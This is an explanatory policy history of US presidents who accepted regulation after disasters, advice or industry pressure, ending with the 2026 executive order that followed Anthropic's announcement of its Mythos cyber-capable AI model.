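Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, criticises both the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the rush to pass it. Federal securities law had until then mostly required companies to disclose information, but the act also regulated how they were run. Romano argues that research available at the time gave little support to several of the new requirements, and that emergency laws should come with safeguards such as an expiry date. Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that the evidence as a whole supported much of the act.

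Congress later exempted smaller companies from one of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's most expensive requirements, an outside audit of their financial controls. The main parts of the act survived a constitutional challenge in 2010. The Supreme Court made it easier for the SEC to remove members of the accounting oversight board that the act had created, but let the board continue.

### Trump and bump stocks

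Trump won the presidency in 2016 with the support of the National Rifle Association (NRA), and told its members in April 2017 that the "assault" on their gun rights was over. On 1 October that year, a gunman in Las Vegas fired into a concert crowd from a hotel window and killed 60 people, including two who later died of their wounds. Several of his rifles had bump stocks, attachments that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun by using its recoil to knock the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger.

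Members of both parties introduced bills to ban bump stocks. The NRA opposed new legislation but said the devices should face more regulation, and it asked ATF, the federal firearms agency, to review whether they were legal. House Speaker Paul Ryan also preferred a rule from the agency, which would spare Republicans a vote on guns.

Little happened until 14 February 2018, when a former student killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, without using a bump stock. Six days later Trump told the Justice Department to propose a ban on bump stocks. At a televised meeting that month he also supported wider background checks and a higher minimum age for buying rifles, but he backed away from both after the NRA objected. He went ahead with the bump-stock ban, which the NRA had already partly accepted. The final rule came out in December 2018, and owners had until March 2019 to destroy their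 bump stocks or hand them in.

The bump stock ban rested on an old law in which Congress had defined a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". ATF had decided more than ten times, under several administrations, that a rifle with a bump stock did not meet that definition (Welty, in *Supreme Court*). After the Las Vegas shooting, it decided the opposite, although the law's wording had not changed. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had introduced one of the bills to ban bump stocks, warned in February 2018 that a ban by rule could be tied up in court for years.

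Michael Cargill, a Texas gun-shop owner, handed in two bump stocks under protest and sued (Justia's *Garland v. Cargill*, 2024). On 14 June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for him, finding that ATF had exceeded its authority by banning the devices (Ballotpedia's *Garland v. Cargill*). The ban had been in force for just over five years. Justice Samuel Alito, who voted with the majority, pointed out that Congress could still ban bump stocks. Four days later, Senate Republicans blocked a bill to do so. Trump's campaign said people should respect the court's decision.

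### Equifax and the problem of chosen cases

In September 2017, the credit bureau Equifax disclosed that hackers had stolen names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from its files. The final count was about 147 million people, nearly half the US population. The hackers got in through a software flaw that Equifax could have fixed two months earlier.

Members of Congress questioned the company's chief executive, who had already lost his job, but they passed no general law on data security. In October Congress made it harder to sue companies like Equifax by cancelling a new rule that would have stopped financial firms from using contract terms to block group lawsuits. Vice President Mike Pence broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate, and Trump signed the measure. The following May, Congress gave people the right to freeze their credit files for free. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575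 million to settle cases that federal and state officials had brought under existing laws.

Congress failed to act even though data-security bills had been circulating for more than a decade. The parties disagreed over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether victims should be able to sue. The harm was also hard to see, because someone whose identity is stolen can rarely trace the theft to a particular breach. Prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military, who may have kept the data for spying instead of selling it to criminals.

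The other four cases are in this section because the president eventually accepted regulation. Choosing cases by their outcome makes disasters look more powerful than they are, because it leaves out the disasters that changed nothing. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave an example of this error in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars who studied a few fast-growing Asian economies had concluded that repressing trade unions helped a country grow. When Geddes looked at a much wider range of developing countries, the connection almost disappeared.

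A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a researcher examined 50 disasters and 50 similar periods without a disaster, all under presidents reluctant to regulate.

| | New regulation | No new regulation |
|---|---|---|
| After a disaster | 5 | 45 |
| Without a disaster | 2 | 48 |

In this example, new regulation followed only 10% of disasters, compared with 4% of cases without a disaster. So disasters matter, but a president's advisers would be wrong to expect new rules after the next one. Someone who looked only at the seven new regulations might conclude that disasters usually bring regulation, because five of the seven (71%) followed a disaster.

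The Equifax case shows that a huge data breach can leave the law mostly unchanged. But adding this one case to four in which regulation followed is not enough to estimate how often a disaster or scandal fails to lead to regulation. The four cases are more useful for comparing how presidents responded and what happened to the rules.

### What differed between the cases

A finished draft helped determine what Congress passed in 1962 and 2002, and the 1962 drug law included a major requirement unrelated to the disaster that prompted it. But a draft was neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to pass. Senators wrote the aviation bill after the attacks and passed it within a month, while the data-security bills did not become law.

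Having an obvious company to blame was not enough to bring about regulation either. Equifax was at least as easy to blame as the airport screening companies, but the victims of its breach had much less reason to keep pressing Congress than the public did in 2001, when millions of people had to decide whether it was safe to fly, or in July 2002, when many of them were watching their retirement savings shrink.

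All three laws passed almost unanimously, which made a veto pointless. Those votes are poor evidence that anyone had changed their mind. In the Congressional Record (1962), Senator Paul Douglas complained just after the 78–0 vote on the drug bill that men who had "openly and secretly fought" Kefauver were now climbing on the bandwagon. Once a popular bill is certain to pass, its opponents gain nothing by voting against it, so they try to weaken it beforehand. The important decisions on the drug bill came in committee and in the room next to Eastland's office.

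The bump-stock ban had the weakest legal basis of the four measures. Congress had written the other three into law, while Trump's ban depended on a new reading of an old statute. This made the ban easier to adopt in the short run, because he needed no votes in Congress. A president who used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies submit their models for testing would be taking the same legal risk.

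### Persuaded or outvoted

A president who signs a law he once opposed may have changed his mind, or he may have failed to stop it. The best evidence of which happened is what he did while he still had a chance of stopping it.

Bush had too few votes in Congress to stop Sarbanes-Oxley. He offered a milder plan in March and another in July, and supported the act only after the Senate had passed it unanimously. It is less clear that he had to accept the airport security law. On 1 November more than half of the House had voted against the Senate's version, so he could probably have blocked it with a veto, at least for a while. But he had already agreed with the Senate that the federal government should take charge of airport security, and he seems to have decided that who employed the screeners was not worth a long delay.

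Kennedy had asked for most of the drug law in April 1962, before the thalidomide disaster gave him the votes to pass it. The disaster also made him bolder. In June his officials had been bargaining with the industry's lawyer over how much to give up, but by August he was publicly demanding a stronger bill.

Only Trump acted without a vote in Congress forcing the issue. He may have been persuaded that bump stocks were too dangerous, or he may have wanted to be seen doing something after the Parkland shooting at little political risk. His retreat on background checks suggests that the risk mattered a good deal to him. Because the NRA partly consented, he could ban one accessory and still call himself a defender of gun rights.

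On AI, as over bump stocks, Congress had not forced Trump's hand by early December 2026.

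## Presidents moved by advisers, evidence or industry

Presidents also change course when Congress is not forcing them to. Richard Nixon froze wages and prices in 1971 after years of opposing controls. Ronald Reagan ordered tighter computer security in 1984, after a film prompted him to ask about hackers, and in 1987 he overruled several departments to back a treaty on the ozone layer. People with access to a president can also talk him out of regulating, as happened after Donald Trump announced a ban on most flavoured vaping products in 2019. He then dropped much of the ban.

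### Nixon freezes wages and prices

Nixon had disliked price controls since 1942, when he worked as a lawyer in the wartime agency that ran them. In August 1970 a Democratic Congress gave him the power to freeze wages and prices, which would let Democrats blame him for inflation if he did not use it. Nixon had not asked for the power and said he did not intend to use it, but he signed the bill because it also extended the Defense Production Act.

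Early in 1971 Nixon's Treasury secretary, John Connally, told Congress that the president was still not interested in controls but would accept a renewal of the power to impose them, according to Financial History (2021). At the end of June, according to PBS, Nixon told his economic advisers, "We will not have a wage-price board."

Nixon reversed himself within seven weeks. Inflation was above 4%, unemployment was about 6%, and foreign governments held far more dollars than the United States could exchange for gold at the promised price. PBS reports that in the second week of August the British ambassador asked the Treasury to convert $3 billion into gold. Connally wanted to stop exchanging dollars for gold. That would make imports more expensive, so he proposed to freeze wages and prices at the same time.

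On Friday 13 August Nixon took Connally and a few other officials to Camp David, the presidential retreat. His chief of staff described the first session in his diary (*H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, 1971). Nixon first said he had tentatively decided to announce a plan and wanted the group to review it. He said spectacular action was easy, but "the question is how to get out from under that action later on". Connally then presented the package, which included an import tax, tax cuts and a freeze until 1 January.

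George Shultz, the budget director, was known to oppose controls and had argued publicly in April for a steady course. Haldeman recorded no open dissent from him that afternoon. Instead, Shultz tried to limit the harm by proposing a short freeze with no exceptions, so that it would not need a large staff, followed by a small board with a limited life. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested three months. Nixon chose 90 days, much closer to what they wanted than to Connally's date.

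Connally's influence is clearest in the debate over gold. Burns argued at length against closing the "gold window", and Nixon told Haldeman after the meeting that he leaned towards Burns's view. But Nixon thought they would have to persuade Connally, and he asked Shultz and another aide to try that evening. On Sunday night Nixon announced that the window was closed.

Connally had less persuading to do on the freeze itself, because Nixon believed the public would applaud it and he faced an election in fifteen months. Nixon never came to believe in controls, though, and warned the group about putting the economy in a bureaucratic "straitjacket".

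Many business leaders welcomed a limit on wages, while the union leader George Meany complained that the plan spared profits. The 90-day freeze grew into a series of boards, exemptions and a second freeze before the president's power to impose controls lapsed in April 1974. Nixon won 49 states in 1972, and inflation fell to 3.4% by the end of that year, but it passed 12% by the end of 1974. Bad harvests and an oil embargo caused much of the rise, but the controls had also created shortages and postponed price increases. Controls on oil prices lasted until 1981, and according to Econlib they are to blame for federal fuel economy rules that are still in place.

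The economist Milton Friedman later recalled that Nixon had asked him not to blame Shultz for the controls. Friedman replied that he blamed Nixon.

### Reagan and the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, the gas that shields the earth from the sun's ultraviolet rays, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Treaty negotiations began in December 1986, and the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pressed for deep cuts in CFCs.

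Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition inside the administration. *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers, lists his allies at Commerce, Agriculture, the budget office and the White House science office. They questioned the science and feared for American industry. Hodel's department also wanted Europe and Japan to ban CFC spray cans before anyone agreed to further cuts. Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Negotiations*, reminded Secretary of State Shultz that the United States had already proposed this and failed.

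In late May newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested a campaign to get people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream. Environmentalists called it the "Ray-Ban Plan", and one pointed out that crops and animals would not wear hats. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*, Hodel's spokesman replied that Hodel did not particularly favor the idea and only wanted Reagan to have several options. An aide added that Reagan had never formally approved the American negotiating position. This complaint about procedure was fair, and it helped send the question to Reagan, who decided against Hodel.

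Shultz wanted a presidential decision too. On 1 June he wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the cabinet's Domestic Policy Council, to press for one. Meese answered the next day that all the interested members should give their views first.

By then the opponents had lost much of their economic argument. On 15 May Moore (1987), a member of the Council of Economic Advisers, had set out the costs and benefits for the Council in *Ozone Background Paper*. He estimated that a freeze on CFC production followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive then or born by 2075. He valued those lives at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 100 to 1. Another 30% cut would save 78,700 more lives, worth $106 billion, and also seemed worthwhile, though its ratio was much smaller.

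The estimate assumed that people would not change their behaviour, which Hodel's suggestion of hats called into question. But even if hats and sun cream had prevented nine in ten of the deaths at no cost, the freeze and first cut would still have been worth about ten times what they cost.

The economists' support was influential because they usually opposed such rules. *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the Council of Economic Advisers' talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June, compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf but backed a strong treaty. The economists also warned that without a treaty, Congress or the courts might impose cuts on American companies alone.

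Reagan wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled his choices on an options memo from the Domestic Policy Council. The hardest question was the further 30% cut:

- The State Department and the EPA wanted it to happen automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it.
- Six other agencies, including Defense and Justice, wanted it only if a majority voted for it.
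- Interior, Commerce and the science office did not want to schedule it at all.

Reagan chose the automatic cut and sided with Shultz on the main disputes. The National Security Archive slightly overstates the outcome when it describes him as rejecting every option that Interior supported, since Interior was on the winning side over trade restrictions.

Nobody knows exactly what settled the matter in those six days. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited Shultz, who, according to Roll Call, had presented the treaty to Reagan as an "insurance policy". The Iran-Contra hearings had also weakened Reagan and his conservative advisers politically. Time suggests that Reagan may have had a personal motive too, because doctors had removed skin cancer from his nose in 1985.

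Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, denies that cost-benefit analysis was decisive and argues that a coalition of scientists and officials won despite long resistance from Reagan's White House. The State Department had settled on a strong position six months before Moore wrote his memo, which partly supports this account. Moore's figures also gave Reagan a reason to schedule the second cut, but no reason to make it automatic instead of requiring a vote. The economists probably did the most to win over undecided officials, while Shultz's influence better explains why Reagan went further than most of his cabinet wanted.

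The CFC industry had already changed its position. DuPont, the world's largest producer, had argued for years that regulators should wait for better science. In September 1986 it said that limiting emissions worldwide would be prudent, because nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. It also said that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if companies had a reason to make them.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change to both science and self-interest. In the summer of 1986, DuPont's own scientists modelled the effect of growing production and found that it would cause significant damage. Its main CFCs were also barely profitable, partly because the American ban on CFCs in spray cans had left factories with spare capacity. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted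 the old chemicals. Without a treaty, DuPont also expected stricter American rules that would not apply to its European competitors.

The government and DuPont therefore influenced each other. Regulators had reduced DuPont's profits from CFCs and threatened to do so again, which gave the company a reason to want a treaty. Its support then made it harder for Hodel to claim that he was protecting American industry. But DuPont did not control what followed. It had asked for a limit on production, and the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut. In March 1988, within a week of a new scientific report, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Electronics firms then switched to cleaning circuit boards with water instead of buying DuPont's substitutes, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs.

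The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0, and governments later strengthened it to require a complete phase-out. Every country has now ratified it, and the ozone layer is recovering.

### A film and a computer-security directive

On 4 June 1983, at Camp David, Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Four days later he retold the plot to officials and members of Congress. According to Kaplan (2016), he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

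On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government computers and communications.

The date of the screening is well documented. The War Zone's *War Games the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously* cites the Reagan Library's list of films Reagan saw. His biographer Lou Cannon also described him telling the story to members of Congress. The claim that Reagan's question led to the directive depends mostly on Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. In an extract on the Barnes & Noble website, Kaplan writes that the question set off fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings.

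That is plausible, but officials had other reasons to act. Jimmy Carter had signed a directive on protecting government communications in 1977. In the summer of 1983, it emerged that a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into computers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and elsewhere. The film probably made Reagan pay attention to a problem that specialists already wanted to solve. One of those specialists, Willis Ware, an engineer who had been warning about computer security since 1967, had advised the screenwriters.

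NSDD-145 put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of computer security across the government, including for some systems that held sensitive but unclassified information. It required nothing of private companies, but the government would encourage and advise them.

In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, widened the definition of "sensitive" information to include many kinds of economic, financial and technological data. Officials had also visited companies that sold access to databases and asked about their foreign customers. The companies, librarians and civil-liberties groups objected that a spy agency was gaining control over information that anyone could buy.

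Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, held hearings, and the White House withdrew Poindexter's definition in March 1987. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, responsible for security standards on unclassified federal computers, with the NSA as an adviser. George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 in 1990.

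Brooks and his allies mostly accepted that government computers needed protection, but they objected to who was in charge and how far that authority reached. The bureau is now called NIST, and both agencies have roles in Trump's June 2026 order on AI.

### Trump retreats on flavoured vaping products

On 11 September 2019 Trump announced in the Oval Office that his administration would ban most flavoured e-cigarettes. More than a quarter of high school students were using e-cigarettes, and doctors were seeing hundreds of cases of an unexplained lung injury in people who vaped. Trump's wife, Melania, sat with him. "She feels very strongly about it," he said, according to KFF Health News' *Once Upon a Time Everything Seemed Ready to Go for Trump's E-Cigarette*. His daughter Ivanka and his counsellor Kellyanne Conway also supported the ban, TribLive reported.

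Legally, the flavours were unusually easy to ban. Companies had needed FDA authorisation to sell e-cigarettes since 2016, but the agency had let them keep selling while it waited for their applications. It could ban the flavours by ending that leniency. According to WHYY's *Politics, industry backlash, stall White House ban on flavored vaping products*, the plan covered mint, menthol, fruit and sweet flavours and left only tobacco.

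Trump's campaign manager, Brad Parscale, privately warned him that the vaping ban could cost him votes in 2020 and paid for polling to support the argument, according to the *Washington Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Campaign Seeks to Soften Vaping Ban* (2019). John McLaughlin, one of the campaign's pollsters, made the same case with a survey for the Vapor Technology Association, a trade group, so he was working for both the president and an industry with a stake in the president's decision. Jezebel's *It Looks Like Donald Trump Isn't Doing a Vape Ban* quotes the *New York Times* on the survey and its sponsor.

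His poll found that a ban would be a serious liability in every state Trump needed. But 94% of respondents had switched from smoking to vaping, as Reason reported, so the poll mainly measured the opinions of people who would lose a product they used. It did not measure how many would change their vote, or how many parents would approve of a ban. Trump still had some cause for concern, because he had won Michigan in 2016 by fewer than 11,000 votes and Reason cites a Gallup estimate of 4.2 million regular vapers nationwide.

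The White House budget office cleared the ban on vaping flavors on 4 November. That evening, on a flight to a rally in Kentucky, Trump refused to sign the decision memo, and his staff cancelled the next morning's news conference. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump backing off banning vaping flavors popular with teens* (2019), citing two unnamed White House and campaign officials, attributes his change of mind to fear of losing voters. Investigators had also begun to connect most of the lung injuries with illegal cannabis cartridges, which weakened one argument for the ban but not the argument about teenagers.

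On 2 January 2020 the FDA announced a narrower policy. It would act against cartridges in fruit, sweet and mint flavours, but menthol cartridges, flavoured liquid for refillable devices and disposable e-cigarettes were exempt. Juul, the largest company, lost little because it had already stopped selling the restricted flavours under government pressure, including the threat of a ban. It had also promised in September not to lobby against the ban. Pressure from smaller companies and vape shops led the administration to narrow it.

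Many teenagers switched to the products Trump had left alone. Among high school students who vaped, the share using disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020.

### Eight cases compared

The table adds the four disaster and scandal cases and places each result on the four-step scale, from a statement (1) to a binding rule (4).

| Case | Trigger | Main advocate in government | Industry position | Legal authority | Final step | Durability |
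|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy: drug law, 1962 | Thalidomide | Senator Kefauver | Opposed; bargained over the text | New statute | 4 | Lasted |
| Nixon: wage and price freeze, 1971 | Inflation and a run on gold | Connally | Many firms welcomed wage limits | 1970 statute | 4 | Ended in 1974, except for oil |
| Reagan: NSDD-145, 1984 | *WarGames* and official studies | Defence and intelligence officials | Database firms objected later | President's authority over agencies | 1 for companies | Congress cut it back in 1987 |
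| Reagan: ozone treaty, 1987 | Ozone hole | Shultz and the EPA | DuPont backed limits | Treaty and the Clean Air Act | 4 | Lasted and became stricter |
| Bush: airport security, 2001 | 11 September attacks | Senators Hollings and McCain | Screening firms opposed losing the work | New statute | 4 | Lasted |
| Bush: Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Enron and WorldCom | Senator Sarbanes | Accounting firms opposed it | New statute | 4 | Lasted, with exemptions |
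| Trump: bump stocks, 2018 | Las Vegas and Parkland shootings | Trump | The NRA accepted a rule | New reading of an old statute | 4 | Struck down in 2024 |
| Trump: vaping, 2020 | Teenage vaping and lung injuries | Melania Trump and Conway | Trade group opposed; Juul agreed to comply | Existing tobacco law | 4, but narrower than planned | Users switched products |

The clearest pattern is that all three laws Congress passed for the purpose have lasted, as has the one treaty the Senate approved. The other four measures relied on powers the president already had or claimed to have. A court ended one, Congress cut back another, the price freeze failed, and the vaping policy left large gaps. A firm legal basis was not enough on its own, since Nixon clearly had the power to freeze prices.

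Industry opposition mattered most when Congress was not about to pass a bill. Drug companies lost in 1962 and accounting firms lost in 2002, when Congress voted almost unanimously for bills they opposed. In the five cases where the president made the main decision himself, he never imposed a strict rule on an industry that was united against it. Nixon had support from business, Reagan had support from DuPont, and Trump had the NRA's partial consent on bump stocks. NSDD-145 imposed nothing on companies, and Trump backed down on vaping when the smaller firms fought back.

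Advisers and family members close to the president did not always get their way. Connally and Shultz did, but when Trump's wife, daughter and counsellor all supported the vaping ban, he sided with his campaign staff, who opposed it.

Eight cases can prove very little. Four of the eight measures failed, and neither Congress nor the Senate had approved any of those four. If a measure's legal basis had no effect on whether it lasted, this pattern would occur by chance once in 70 times. But the vaping policy could reasonably count as a partial success, since the restricted cartridges largely left the market. With three failures instead of four, the figure becomes one in 14.

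Even those odds assume a random sample, but most of these cases were chosen because of how they ended. The sample includes no cases in which a treasury secretary argued for regulation and the president refused, though these may be the most common kind. Congress also tends to pass laws on subjects where support is already broad, so a measure's popularity may explain both why it became law and why it survived.

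## From Anthropic's Mythos model to the June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after Anthropic announced the AI model that prompted it. The announcement, the signed order and a leaked draft are public. Much of what happened in between is known only from officials and industry figures who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of these sources had a stake in how the story was told.

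### A model too dangerous to sell

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Mythos found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

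Such a model is useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could then repair their systems before anyone else had a similar tool. Anthropic still hoped to make models this capable generally available once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

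The company had already been discussing the model's abilities with US officials. No federal rule required it to do so.

### The official response

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury and warned them to protect their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event, so the meeting was easier to arrange than the headlines suggested.

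Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on 17 April, and officials called the conversation "productive and constructive". When reporters asked Trump about it, he replied, "I have no idea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says*, 2026). Ten days into the administration's response, his staff were apparently running it with little involvement from him.

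The administration wanted Mythos for its own agencies, although the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk weeks earlier. But in late April the White House reportedly told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to about 70 more organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal and an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg. Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint," and said it was discussing the expansion with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

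Kahn described this as ad hoc licensing of a single model. Nobody has published a legal order backing the White House's objection, so Anthropic may have been free to ignore it. But the company had reason to be careful because it was already in court against the government.

Officials were also working on a general policy. At the end of April the National Cyber Director's office met technology companies and trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was preparing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models before federal, state and local governments used them. The same week, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on other plans.

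On 4 May the New York Times reported the most ambitious of these. Trump was considering an order to set up a working group on AI, and one proposal was a government review process for new models (Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026)). Axios added that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them. A White House official dismissed talk of possible orders as "speculation".

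Hassett went further in public, suggesting that the administration would license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to Kahn, the remark prompted Susie Wiles's post about not picking winners and losers. By the time an order was ready for Trump, its drafters had settled on a voluntary system.

### The cancelled signing

During the week of 18 May, officials described the draft to the industry. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Three sources told Cai, Haslett and Wendler (*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, 2026) that industry representatives asked for 14 days instead. OpenAI supported the outline, and Kahn reports that Anthropic did too.

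Officials also briefed David Sacks. He told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter window, according to the Washington Post's *Silicon override* (2026).

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to a signing the next afternoon. That night Sacks began raising objections. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", a senior White House official told Cai and colleagues. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Guests received an apology by email.

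Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, but he did not say which parts of the order would do so.

Sacks warned that voluntary review would turn into licensing, and he told Trump that it could also hold up small updates to existing models. Officials who had worked on the draft answered that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. Their argument was stronger, since the draft covered only models whose cyber abilities passed a threshold and did not require developers to take part. But Trump seems to have heard their answer too late or not at all.

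Reports differ on whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped to stop the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before he announced the postponement. Semafor also credits them, and says the industry's arguments appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Musk called the story false and wrote that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said the same of Zuckerberg (Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*).

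Musk and Zuckerberg both had reason to play down their influence, but one of the Post's sources supports their account of the timing. The source said Trump decided to postpone after talking to Sacks and others in the industry, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon, and then told his staff the order could not go forward. If so, the two executives may have made him firmer in his decision, but they did not cause the cancellation. The evidence that Sacks influenced the decision is stronger, because several news organisations report his call and he did not answer Politico's request for comment.

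Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was also partly due to absent chief executives, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send more junior people. The short notice, about a day, may explain the absences. They probably mattered less than the phone call, because Trump eventually signed the order without a ceremony.

### Revived in twelve days

After the cancellation, according to Raw Story, a senior official insisted that the order was only postponed and that Trump might still accept it with a clause or two changed, and this is roughly what happened.

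WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which relies largely on two unnamed officials, credits Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving the order. They argued that the administration could not put off a policy indefinitely. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that their models would only become more powerful. Bessent also wanted the order because he hoped to explore a similar arrangement with China, and those talks were on hold until the US had a domestic policy.

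Aides worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. Trump concluded that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window and gave his approval that night. He signed the order on Tuesday 2 June.

Politico had published the May draft on 22 May, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced it in full, so anyone can compare it with the signed version. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called them "nearly identical". Apart from minor edits, there are two differences. The government's period of access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials whom the drafters of the framework had to consult. (The May version had named only the head of NIST, the standards institute inside the Commerce Department.)

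The comparison also helps to check who won which points. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a source who said that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models. It also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for the clause on licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and limited to advanced models, and it contained the licensing clause word for word. Sacks may have won these points earlier, or defended them in June against officials who wanted compulsory testing. The shorter window is the only concession visible in the text after his call to Trump, and he had asked for it before the cancellation.

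### What is in Executive Order 14409

Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with the government's own defences and requires nothing of companies. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their networks and told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. He also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including access to the most capable models where appropriate.

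Within 30 days the Treasury had to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that chose to join. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which ones developers should patch first. This responds directly to Mythos, because a model that finds thousands of flaws can produce more reports than the software's maintainers can handle.

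Putting the Treasury in charge puzzled some specialists, since CISA and NIST usually do this work. One industry source asked Axios what the department knew about the subject. The Treasury was probably chosen because Bessent had led the response since the first day and was worried about the banks.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that decision are classified. Biden's reporting rule used a public threshold based on computing power, which a company could check for itself before training a model. The tests under Trump's order measure the dangerous ability more directly, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

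Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but worried that the government could "weaponize" this discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). A hostile designation does limited damage as long as participation is voluntary, but it would do much more if another law attached penalties to the same list.

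The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design a framework through which developers could give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Developers and officials would then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive it early.

A 30-day window makes the scheme much easier to run than a 90-day one. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified and the government had used the full 90 days on each, it would have had about six models under review at any time, compared with about two under a 30-day limit.

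A clause in the order's section on frontier models says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Sacks wrote on X that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). This overstates the clause, which stops officials from using that section as their authority for a licence but not from using another law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

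### Two common mistakes

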